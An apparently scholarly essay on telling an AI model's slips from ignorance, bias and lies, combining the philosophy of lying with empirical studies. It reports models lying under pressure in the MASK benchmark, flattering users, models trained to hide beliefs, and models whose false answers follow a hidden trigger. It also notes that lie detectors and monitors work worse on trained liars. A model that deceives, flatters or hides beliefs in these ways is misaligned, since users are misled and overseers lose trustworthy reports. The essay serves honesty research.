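In 2025, users discovered that asking for the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, makes models correct themselves over and over. In one exchange a user posted, a Qwen model produced a parrot, wrote that this was wrong, and then did the same with a horse and a coral. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* described ChatGPT's attempts at the same task as "stammering".

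*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang of why models produce the wrong emoji. According to Huang, a model asked for a seahorse emoji builds a final hidden state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". No row of the output matrix matches that combination, so the model outputs a token with a similar row, such as the emoji for a horse or a fish. The model can first detect the mismatch with the request when it processes the wrong emoji as input.

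This comes close to a slip. The output was meant to express a fairly specific state, the failure happens at the last step and serves no purpose, and the wrong emoji is closely related to the target, as "cat" is to "dog". The model also tries to correct the error without a complaint from the user, which Broersen's account of chatbot apologies doesn't cover.

But the model also has a false belief, or something that works like one. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who suggests that models may treat the emoji as real because so many people do, or because it is a reasonable guess given how many other sea animals have one. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but it was rejected in 2018. The right answer was that there is no such emoji, so announcing one is a mistake, and producing a horse is a failure to carry out that mistaken plan. A person who remembers the emoji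 and searches for it on their phone is in much the same position. They may tap the horse by accident and delete it, but being more careful won't get them a seahorse. The Qwen model got out of the loop only when it gave up the belief and wrote, after several failed attempts, that no seahorse emoji exists.

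## Whether a slip can be an assertion or a lie

There is no seahorse emoji, but a model that treats it as real and says it exists is mistaken, not lying. A slip looks more like a lie, because someone who points at a dog and says "That's a cat" has said something they believe is false. Whether the slip is a lie depends on what else lying requires and, for a model, on whether models can assert anything.

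### The standard definition, condition by condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks the standard definition of a lie into four conditions. The table applies them to the slip.

| Condition | Does "That's a cat", said by a slip, meet it? |
|---|---|
| The speaker makes a statement | Doubtful, because they did not mean to utter "cat" |
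| They believe the statement is false | Yes, they know that the animal is a dog |
| They address it to another person | Usually |
| They intend that person to believe it | No, they wanted the listener to believe it was a dog |

The slip clearly fails the last condition, so it is not a lie on this definition. It may also fail the first, depending on what counts as a statement. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a speaker who states something wants the listener to recognise that the speaker meant to use the spoken words in a standard sense. The speaker wanted this for "dog" but not for "cat", so on their account the speaker has not stated that the animal is a cat. If any meaningful sentence said to someone counts as a statement, the slip fails only the last of the four conditions.

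The second condition is about what the speaker believes, so the statement itself may be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there. On the standard definition he has lied, although what he said was true. A slip can also be true by accident, as when a speaker mistakes a distant cat for a dog, means to say "dog", and says "cat" instead.

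A slip can still leave a listener with a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan allowed that people can deceive unintentionally, so they could say that the speaker deceived the listener. Other philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and would say only that the speaker misled the listener.

### Lies without an intention to deceive

Many philosophers now deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who cheated and tells the dean that he did not. The student expects the dean to know he is guilty and does not care whether the dean believes him. He denies cheating because the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson counts this as a lie. If he is right, something other than the intention to deceive must separate lies from slips.

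The encyclopedia sets out several replacements, all of which keep the requirement that the speaker does not believe the statement.

| Definition | What replaces the intention to deceive | Does the slip escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Carson, by context | In this context, speaking guarantees the truth of the statement, and the speaker does not think otherwise | Not clearly |
| Carson, by intention | The speaker intends to guarantee the truth of the statement | Yes |
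| Jennifer Saul | The speaker believes that the context is one in which speaking guarantees truth | Only through a special exemption |
| Roy Sorensen | The speaker asserts the statement | Only if people cannot assert by accident |
| Andreas Stokke | The speaker proposes that everyone in the conversation accept the statement | Only if people cannot propose by accident |
| Don Fallis (2012) | The speaker intends to communicate something false | Yes |

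Carson's definition by context handles slips worst. In ordinary conversation, people vouch for what they say. The speaker who says "cat" for "dog" has uttered a false sentence, believes it is false, and has no thought of not vouching for it. Unless "statement" already requires the speaker to have meant those words, an innocent slip counts as a lie under this definition. His definition by intention avoids this, because the speaker meant to vouch for "That's a dog".

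Saul's definition excludes speakers who are victims of a linguistic error or a malapropism (a wrong word that sounds like the right one, such as "allegory" for "alligator"). The slip meets all her other conditions, so it would count as a lie without this exemption. The exemption gives the right result but doesn't explain why slips are different.

Sorensen requires an assertion to be plausible to someone who has nothing else to go on. "That's a cat" is plausible enough to a person who can't see the animal, so this requirement doesn't exclude the slip either. Fallis revised his definition of lying because an earlier version wrongly counted some ironic remarks as lies. The revision requires the speaker to intend to communicate something false, which also excludes slips, because a person who slips has no such intention.

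The cheating student means to say that he did not cheat, whether or not the dean believes him, whereas the speaker who slips never meant to tell anyone that the animal was a cat. A definition of lying can therefore drop the intention to deceive and still exclude slips, as long as it requires the speaker to intend to assert what they say.

### What the speaker has said

A speaker who says "cat" when they mean to say "dog" has either said something true very badly or said something false by accident. The philosopher David Kaplan's view favours the first description, because he held that a speaker's intention decides which word they have used. On the simplest version of this view, someone who intends to say "dog" has said "dog", whatever sounds they make.

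In *Just Words*, Stojnić (2021) argues against this from the psychology of speaking, because the most active word can be one the speaker did not intend. In her example, someone who wants to say "racquet" selects "bat". She holds that this person has said "bat", just as someone who reaches for a racquet and picks up a bat has picked up a bat.

Kaplan's defenders could reply that the speaker must also have had a second intention, aimed at "bat". Stojnić finds this implausible, since "bat" was selected without the speaker intending it. Even if such an intention existed, the speaker would probably be unaware of it, so it could not give speakers the authority over their own words that Kaplan had in mind. *Words on Psycholinguistics* (2016) also uses slips to argue against Kaplan, and Miller, in *Words Without Intentions*, gives another argument that intentions do not determine which word a speaker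 has used.

On Stojnić's account, what a speaker has said depends on the stage of speaking at which the error occurred. A participant in the laboratory experiments who said "darn bore" for "barn door" had selected "barn" and "door" before the first sounds swapped. By Stojnić's criterion, that person said "barn door" with the wrong sounds, even though "darn" and "bore" are both English words. Someone who says "cat" for "dog" selected the wrong word, so they have said "cat".

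Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, extend the argument from words to meanings. Suppose someone wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. The sentence doesn't mean what the speaker meant, but Stone and Stojnić argue that it is false, not meaningless, and that a quiz contestant who said it would lose the point even if the slip was obvious.

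A more lenient quizmaster might allow a correction, so the example partly reflects the rules of quizzes. Even so, if the sentence had not been false, it would be hard to explain what the contestant was correcting. Another of their examples doesn't depend on quiz rules. A doctor writes a text to their child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor never meant to give any.

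Listeners sometimes respond to what a speaker would normally mean instead of the words the speaker used. Pacific Standard's *Why We Misspeak* gives the puzzle of how many of each animal Moses took on the ark. People tend to answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. This is another reason to distinguish what a sentence means from what it gets across.

### The reply from intentions

Philosophers who follow Paul Grice explain what people say in terms of what they intend to communicate. *A Gricean Theory of Malaprops* defends the view that nobody can really say something without meaning it, and treats malapropisms as a kind of mispronunciation. On this view, a person who calls an alligator an "allegory" has said "alligator" but mispronounced it.

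Treating a slip as a mispronunciation is more convincing for malapropisms than for saying "cat" instead of "dog", since those two words have no sounds in common. According to the usual theories of speaking, a speaker who says "cat" here has selected the wrong word and then pronounced it correctly, so the error is in the selection.

A follower of Grice could instead accept that the speaker produced the word "cat" but deny that they said, in the full sense, that the animal was a cat. Stone and Stojnić's view allows this, because they separate what a sentence means from whether the speaker asserted anything. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "say".

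If asserting something requires intending to communicate it, the slip is not an assertion. Other philosophers hold that to assert something is to become answerable for its truth. On that view, "That's a cat" could be an accidental assertion, which the speaker withdraws by adding "dog, I mean". It still wouldn't be a lie, because the speaker never intended to become answerable for it.

### Meaning without intentions in a chatbot

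Stone and Stojnić developed their argument to resolve a conflict about chatbots. People treat chatbot output as meaningful, and many philosophers hold that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, but chatbots do not seem to have such intentions. Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaning requires intention, partly because human slips have meaning without it.

In their view, output counts as language if a process selects words that have the right history. English has two words spelled "racket". The first came through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the second imitates a noise. During training, a model's internal representations of the two become more distinct, because "tennis" and "serve" tend to appear near the first, and "din" and "banging" near the second. The training text also connects the model's words to people's earlier uses of them.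 Marks that a wave leaves on a beach have no such history, even if they spell "Spain".

The model does not have to follow the conventions of English on purpose. Stone and Stojnić compare it to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves because its designers built it to produce legal ones.

People can call an output false without deciding whether the model believes or intends anything. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it was reading "every word" of them, although it had not retrieved the texts. The reply was false in ordinary English, but its meaning does not show whether it was a lie, a slip or something else.

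The account is harder to apply when random sampling picks "cat" although the network gave "dog" a higher score. Sampling is the last step in selecting a word, so the most natural answer is that the system produced "cat", even though nobody meant the resulting false sentence.

### Whether models assert anything

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that makes assertions, asks questions and has beliefs. They call it the performance–existence fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

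This is a good reply to anyone who cites wrong answers as proof that models can't assert, but it does not show that they can. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what an intention to communicate would be in ChatGPT, given how the program works.

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbot outputs have no literal meaning and that users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. People can still learn from such a game. For example, someone who pictures Italy as a boot can learn where the town of Crotone is by hearing that it lies on the arch. On this view, the character a chatbot plays could lie or misspeak within the game, but the program itself could not.

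Mallory also reports the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that asserting anything requires the ability to lie. People can assert something sincerely only if they could have chosen to say what they did not believe, and Williams thought that machines lack the will to make this choice. Language models can easily output falsehoods on instruction, but this does not refute the argument, because whether they choose to do so is still disputed.

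In a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn consider a different condition, that asserting something puts the speaker's credibility at risk and that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. They argue that the chatbots they examined have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them. If so, those chatbots were not good candidates for making assertions.

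Others call chatbot output bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Michael Hicks and colleagues applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024. If a model's output had no connection to the truth, the model could neither slip nor lie, because slips are accidental departures from the right answer and lies are deliberate ones.

"Indifferent to the truth" describes Qwen3-0.6B's answers on the logic problems much better than it describes the model's scores. The model always answered YES, but its scores for YES and NO still largely separated valid conclusions from invalid ones.

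If models assert nothing, they cannot lie, because lying requires asserting something. They also cannot misspeak in the full sense, since misspeaking is failing to say what one meant. They could still slip in the wider sense of producing something other than what they were set to produce. Slips of this kind need not involve speech, as when a person pours coffee into the sugar jar.

### Honesty as agreement between representation and output

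AI researchers use the word "honest" in several ways. Stone and Stojnić quote an OpenAI team that said honest models should not fabricate information or mislead users. Under another definition, a system is honest if what it asserts matches what it internally represents as true. This definition is attractive because researchers can test it by comparing a probe's reading with the output, without having to establish what the model intends.

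The idea resembles an old one about people. Thomas Aquinas thought that the Latin word for a lie aptly suggested speaking against one's own mind. Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum* describes untruthfulness as a conflict between what someone thinks and what they say. Pepp treats this conflict as the basis of lying but not all of it, since people also say things they do not believe when they joke.

Slips are a counterexample to the agreement definition. Under that definition, someone who thinks "dog" but says "cat" is dishonest because their speech doesn't match their thought, but hardly anyone would call such a slip dishonest.

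The same problem arises with Qwen3-0.6B. The probe got about 122 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong. Even if all these errors were among the 600 invalid conclusions, the probe would still have contradicted the model's YES about 478 times. If the probe shows what the model represents as true and a YES is an assertion, those roughly 478 answers were dishonest. Moving the threshold between YES and NO would then make the model much more honest without changing anything it represents, which would be strange.

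The definition also allows some deception. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Her statement passes the test because it matches her belief, although she is trying to deceive John.

Deciding which internal state counts is also difficult. Pepp discusses a British professor whose hiring decisions suggest that, deep down, she believes British degrees are better than foreign ones. When she considers the evidence, she judges the two equally good. To protect university funding, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. She seems to be lying, although her words match her deeper belief. In a model, probes on different layers can give different results, so whether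 an answer counts as honest could depend on which layer is probed.

### Two ways to repair the definition

Researchers could keep the comparison and call a mismatch unreliability instead of dishonesty. They could still measure how often a system's answers depart from the information it encodes, without accusing it of dishonesty when random sampling picks the wrong word. But a slip, a constant bias towards answering YES and a deliberate lie would all count the same. A system that is usually accurate but misleads users when the stakes are high could then score better than one that makes frequent, harmless slips.

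The alternative is to call a mismatch dishonest only if an aim produced it, such as pleasing the user or avoiding a consequence of telling the truth. This standard fits how people judge each other, but it requires evidence about aims, which a single mismatch cannot provide. It also means that if models have no aims, none of their answers is dishonest, however often they mislead people. And it would give developers a reason to describe every embarrassing answer as a slip.

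Whether a wrong answer is a slip or a lie depends largely on what counts as an aim. Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, and Stone and Stojnić trace this partly to training on the preferences of human raters, who often like agreeable answers. Suppose a model encodes the right answer but outputs the user's wrong one because training rewarded agreement. This is not a slip, because the error achieves what training rewarded. It need not involve an intention either, but some definitions of lying don't require one, such as Smith's 2004 definition, which refers to the function of the behaviour instead.

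If "dishonest" is meant as an accusation, the better fix is to require an aim, and the evidence should be strong enough to support the accusation. A researcher who has only a probe result and an output should report that the model is unreliable.

### Who answers for a slip

A speaker who has not lied may still be to blame. A surgeon who means the left kidney but says "right" to a colleague has not lied and has no false belief about the patient, but the patient could reasonably blame the surgeon for what happens next. The philosophers Santiago Amaya and John Doris call failures like this performance mistakes. They argue that people can be responsible for a mistake that does not come from a moral defect, if they have no excuse for it. This challenges the common view that blame requires a moral defect.

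One reason to blame the surgeon is that confusing left and right is a well-known error, and the surgeon could have guarded against it by marking the patient's skin or asking the colleague to repeat the instruction.

With a chatbot, it is less clear whom to blame. Philip Nickel argues that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel hold that such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Löhr agrees that this account works for simple transactions. For example, if an Amazon voice assistant orders socks instead of chocolate, Amazon has to correct the mistake.

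Löhr thinks it fails for many ordinary statements. Suppose a future Amazon assistant that learns from its owner wrongly says that the sun is shining. Amazon had warned buyers that it would make errors while learning, and no engineer controlled that sentence. Yet a person who makes a false statement normally owes the listener an apology or an explanation. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that chatbots do not really speak, and he prefers the first option.

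The gap is smaller for slips that come from random sampling. Nobody can predict which draw will produce "cat" instead of "dog", but the company that sets the temperature can estimate how often this will happen. It can lower the temperature, or use greedy decoding where accuracy matters, and it can correct a lean towards YES once someone has measured it. The company is therefore in much the same position as the surgeon, who also knows what kind of error to expect. It cannot avoid blame by giving a general warning that errors will occur, just as a surgeon could not avoid blame by telling patients that doctors sometimes confuse left and right.

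The company cannot correct a slip the way a speaker would. A person who says "sorry, I meant the left one" takes back the wrong word and will usually say the right one next time. A chatbot can output the same apology, but it is just as likely to give the wrong word when asked the same question in a new conversation with the same weights and settings.

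## How to tell a slip from ignorance, bias and lying

To correct a chatbot's wrong answers, a company first has to find out what kind of errors they are. By 2023, several groups had noticed that probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Some compared this gap to deception because, if a probe could find the truth inside a model, the model seemed to be outputting statements that it encoded as false.

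In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models now mainly of historical interest. They obtained each model's answer in two ways. A query compared the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, such as "true" and "false", and a probe used the final hidden state to estimate whether an answer was correct. For example, when the question was whether Sting is a police officer, the query favoured "yes" but the probe favoured "no".

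Both methods produce probabilities, so the researchers could check how confident each one was when they disagreed. They sorted the disagreements into three classes.

| Class | Query | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confidently wrong | Unsure |
| Heterogeneity | Does better on some questions | Does better on others |
| "Deception" | Confidently wrong | Confidently right |

The word "deception" is in quotation marks because it follows earlier usage and does not mean that the models had any intention. The table below gives each method's accuracy for GPT-J and a weighted average of the two.

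| Questions | Query | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident "deception" was rare, and the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a substantial number of confident "deception" cases, and the probe made many errors there too. The query was about 50% accurate on CREAK, which is what a model would score by giving every claim the same answer if half the claims were true. Some of the apparent deception may therefore have been a bias towards one answer, like Qwen3-0.6B's bias towards YES. Liu and colleagues thought that a better prompt could change the CREAK results considerably.

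In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about the same work, Casper (2023) imagines a model that is 70% accurate and a probe that is 75% accurate. The probe could be right and the model wrong on 15% of the questions, and the reverse could be true on another 10%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model hides the truth on 5% of them. The weighted average beat the probe in four of the six comparisons, which suggests that something like this happened. Each method must have had some information that the other lacked.

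The probe also had an unfair advantage because it had learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. Training GPT2-XL itself on correct answers made it 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, though 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Much of the original gap therefore came from the difference in training. The probe was also better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gave to answers more closely matched how often those answers were right.

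A disagreement between a probe and the model's answer is therefore only a reason to look further. The first step is to check whether the model encoded the right answer at all. The probe should detect it better than the model's output scores or the visible text of its answer, which are easier to get. On the written logic conclusions, for example, a classifier that used only visible features beat the probe. If the output scores already favour the right answer, as when sampling picks a less likely token, the researcher doesn't need a probe. If only a probe finds the right answer, the model may contain it without using it.

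### Asking the question again

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can separate occasional errors from consistent ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each trivia question 30 times at temperature 1, then sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. The table lists the main patterns and the diagnosis each suggests.

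| Pattern over 30 answers | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Right at least half of the time, with occasional errors | Slips caused by sampling |
| The same wrong answer at least half of the time, but the right one appears | A bias or a strong rival answer |
| The same wrong answer at least half of the time, and the right one never appears | A wrong belief, a recall failure or a lie |
| One right and one wrong answer about equally often | Two competing answers |
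| More than ten different answers | Ignorance |

Together with refusals to answer, these patterns covered 96% of the errors that one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, made on the questions.

The researchers then used a probe to pick one of the 30 answers to each question. This hardly improved accuracy when the model was already mostly right, but raised it by 30 to 40 points in some groups where the right answer was in the minority. Orgad and colleagues concluded that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one.

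The size of those gains partly reflects how they formed the groups. If the most common answer is wrong for every question in a group, choosing it will always fail, and any method that sometimes chooses another can only do better. The stronger evidence is that using the probe also raised accuracy on each task as a whole. Even this shows only that the model's states help to recognise a right answer, as in the Volvo example. Gekhman and colleagues later gained little from choosing answers this way.

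### Trying to repair the error

Another test is to let the model retry a question it got wrong. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tried this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first had each model answer each question six times. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six answers were right and as not knowing it if all six were wrong, and set aside the few questions in between.

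They then put the questions each model could answer correctly into different prompts and looked for new errors. The mildest prompt contained an instruction to be accurate and one example question with its answer. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, which had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, now named the Arctic fox. The three milder prompts led to errors on 4% to 14% of these questions, and a fourth, which began with three wrong answers to other questions, led to errors on 11% to 24%.

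Next, the researchers added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, but at most 3.2% of the errors on unknown ones. Some difference was inevitable, because the models had already answered every known question correctly six times and every unknown one wrongly six times. Still, rewording a prompt may fix an error when the model knows the answer, while an error from ignorance usually requires an outside source.

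*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tried a repair that didn't depend on wording. It measured how a model's internal activity differed between right and wrong answers, then pushed the activity toward the right ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model knew the answer to, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it didn't. The gap confirms that the two kinds of error differ, although most errors of both kinds remained.

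Neither study can show that a model doesn't know the answers it never gave. Six failed attempts could also mean that the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it. Before concluding that a model doesn't know something, a researcher should try written reasoning and a first-token cue.

The later work also found that models can be highly certain when they get known questions wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) described cases in which a model knows the answer to the original question but, when the prompt changes slightly, gives a wrong answer with high certainty. In HACK, such cases made up 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

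These confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. Llama's confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by about 26% on average, against 5% for random sets of its errors of the same size. Slips caused by chance should not overlap this much. More likely, the model has a strong rival answer that it gives whenever the prompt no longer favours the right one.

The most direct test for a built-in bias is to apply a constant correction, such as the moved threshold that repaired many of Qwen3-0.6B's answers. A constant correction would not repair slips. If chance turns some YES answers into NO and about as many NO answers into YES, shifting the scores towards YES prevents some wrong NO answers but causes more wrong YES answers.

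### Changing the incentive or the audience

None of these tests directly checks whether an error serves an aim. An error that does should be more common when there is something to gain from it.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with more than 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt pressures the model to state the fact falsely, for instance in a press statement. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark uses six kinds of pressure, including requests to repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics or continue a misleading draft.

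The researchers also asked the model about the same fact neutrally three times, and if the answer was yes or no, they added two indirect questions as a further check. They treated consistent replies as the model's belief, and counted an answer under pressure as a lie only if it contradicted that belief. A model that was consistently wrong about the poverty rate and repeated its wrong figure under pressure would be inaccurate but not lying. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief didn't count as lies either.

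By this measure, among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Grok 2 in 63%. Another language model did the marking, and its marks matched the researchers' in 86.4% of a sample of 150 cases.

Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into their examples and did not check for it separately. But a changed prompt can cause errors even without an incentive to state a falsehood, as it did for Greenland's national animal. A fair control would be a prompt of similar length and style with no such incentive. The milder prompts in the 2024 study caused errors on at most 14% of known questions. The models and questions were different, but this suggests that harmless changes of wording explain only a small part of the rates in MASK.

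A stronger version of the test would reverse the incentive. Suppose a model understates a poverty rate for a government's press office and overstates it for the opposition's, but gives the right figure when asked neutrally. Neither random errors nor a constant bias towards low numbers would produce this pattern.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a monitor to separate deception from ordinary error. They gave it each question, the tested model's written reasoning, its answer and the correct answer. The monitor flagged an answer as deceptive only if it could identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and evidence that the misleading was deliberate. Neither a wrong answer nor an instruction to give one was enough. The monitor's flags agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is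 perfect.

The tested models also rated each answer on how likely it was to be true (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, sometimes gave deceptive answers to MASK and similar questions without being told to answer wrongly. On average, they rated these answers higher for commitment than for belief. For answers that the monitor hadn't flagged, average commitment was never higher than average belief.

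To test whether the ratings reflected the role a model was playing when it answered, the researchers had the models rate the same answers again in a new conversation with only the question and the answer. The models gave flagged answers an average probability of being true of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. Low belief in the original conversation also predicted which answers the monitor had flagged, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.88.

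But low belief can't separate a lie from a slip. Someone who says "cat" for "dog" would, like a liar, rate the sentence as false if they heard it again. The same problem affects a check in MASK, in which GPT-4o later reported whether it had lied and agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. These ratings and reports can help rule out a sincere mistake, but to tell a slip from a lie, a researcher still needs evidence that the false statement served an aim, either from the model's reasoning or from what happens when the incentive changes.

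### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for the five tests.

| Test | Slip | Ignorance | Built-in bias | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the right answer present inside the model? | Yes, and often in the output scores | No | Perhaps, since a bias can cover either knowledge or ignorance | Yes |
| What happens when the model answers again? | Mostly right answers, with scattered errors | Many different answers, or one habitual guess | Errors in the same direction | The same false answer while the reason for it remains |
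| Does a cue or a second chance restore the right answer? | Usually | Only by luck, or if the cue gives the answer away | If it counteracts the bias | If it removes the reason to lie |
| Does a constant correction repair the errors? | No, because they have no common direction | No, it only changes the guesses | Yes, if the right answer is present | Rarely, because they depend on the subject or the audience |
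| Do the errors follow incentives or the audience? | No | No | No | Yes |

The table has no separate column for mistakes that come from a wrong belief. These look much like ignorance, except that the model confidently gives the same wrong answer and rates it as true.

A researcher needs results from several rows to make a diagnosis. A lie and a bias can each produce the same wrong answer every time, and a slip and a lie can each leave the right answer detectable inside the model. Probability theory provides a way to combine the results.

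### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a heater has a five-year guarantee, when it actually has a two-year one. Based on similar past errors, the shop gives the four explanations starting weights of 2 for a slip, 5 for ignorance, 2 for a bias and 1 for a lie. The odds against a lie are 9 to 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The shop first has the chatbot answer the same customer's question ten more times, and nine of the answers are "five years". It then asks the question ten times as a member of staff who handles returns, and nine of those answers are "two years". For each explanation, the shop estimates how likely each result would be if that explanation were true, then multiplies:

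$$\text{final weight} = \text{starting weight} \times P(\text{result 1} \mid \text{explanation}) \times P(\text{result 2} \mid \text{explanation})$$

| Explanation | Starting weight | Chance of result 1 | Chance of result 2 | Final weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 2 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 4% |
| Ignorance | 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 2% |
| Bias | 2 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.240 | 28% |
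| Lie | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.560 | 66% |

The first result nearly rules out a slip, because a slip should not recur nine times in ten. It doesn't help distinguish a bias from a lie, since it is equally likely under either. The second result does help distinguish them, because a lie told to make a sale has no purpose when staff ask the question. It also counts heavily against ignorance, since the chatbot has now given the right answer nine times. The odds of a lie have moved from 9 to 1 against to about 2 to 1 in favour.

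Suppose instead that nine of the first ten answers had been right, and that the chance of this result is 0.8 if the error was a slip, 0.02 if it came from ignorance, 0.05 if it came from a bias and 0.1 if it was a lie. That single test would raise the probability of a slip from 20% to 84%.

The conclusion depends on the estimates, and the weakest is the 0.15, which assumes that a bias would seldom disappear when someone else asks the question. But the Greenland example shows that small changes to a prompt can change an answer for no obvious reason. If the right estimate were 0.4, a bias would become the most likely explanation, at 51% against 45% for a lie. The shop could test this by rewording the customer's question without changing who is asking. The multiplication also assumes that, under each explanation, the first result doesn't affect the chance of the second. If it does, the second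 estimate has to take the first result into account.

### When a bias looks like a policy

A constant bias towards one answer can look deliberate when it happens to benefit someone. Suppose a seller's chatbot answers YES whenever a customer asks whether a product is safe, even if the product has known faults, and so seems to be protecting sales. If the customer asks instead whether the product is dangerous, a chatbot biased towards YES will still answer YES, while one that protects sales will answer NO. Tests of incentives should therefore include questions where the bias and the supposed aim lead to different answers.

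Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose a model answers a neutral question correctly but agrees with any user who states a wrong answer. The model has the right answer, repeats the error for the same user, and answers correctly once the user's opinion is removed. Its errors also vary with the audience. This looks like a lie on every row of the table, but training that rewarded agreement could have produced it as a habit, without any aim to mislead.

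One test would be to change what pleases the user, by having the user state the same wrong answer but add that they will be grateful for any correction. A model with a simple habit of agreeing would still agree, while one that adapts to what the user wants would give the right answer. But even a model that adapts might only have learned a more detailed habit. It seems more accurate to call flattery a bias that depends on the audience, and to leave open whether it is also a lie until there is better evidence that the model has an aim.

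### Consistent lies and trained falsehoods

Repeating a question does not expose a speaker who lies every time. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something when asked about it directly. One treated every user as female. When it translated a user's sentence about going to a bakery into French, it chose feminine word forms, and its reasoning explained the choice by the user's sex. But when the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it denied having any information. The translation is better evidence than any number of denials, because the task required the model to use the information and did not prompt the model to hide it.

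The researchers tested two kinds of probe and a classifier that used output probabilities. On models that had only been told to lie, these detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.) On models trained to lie, this fell to 0.50 to 0.65. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. A model that didn't write down its reasoning would be harder to detect.

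Training can also produce falsehoods that aren't lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green may come to believe it, or may learn the reply as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained for research on lying, and found limited evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. Both successes and failures at detecting lies in those models are therefore hard to interpret.

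Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. On average, two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true. In one of them, neither the ratings nor the output probabilities separated false answers from true ones better than chance. Asad and colleagues say that such models behave as though they believe the falsehood. But the trigger was still in the conversation when the models gave their ratings, so it may have made the ratings false too.

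These errors would also fail most tests for a slip. They recur only when the trigger is present, and the model doesn't retract them. They resemble a built-in bias that applies only to some inputs. A researcher who tests only messages without the trigger could easily miss it.

### When the probe is wrong

Even if the other results are sound, the diagnosis can fail because a probe has detected the wrong thing. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, whether or not the result is true. Their example is Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu and, according to one of their sample sentences, studied in Chicago for a time. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may answer "Chicago" both when asked where he studied and when asked where he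 was born, and its internal activity may look much the same each time.

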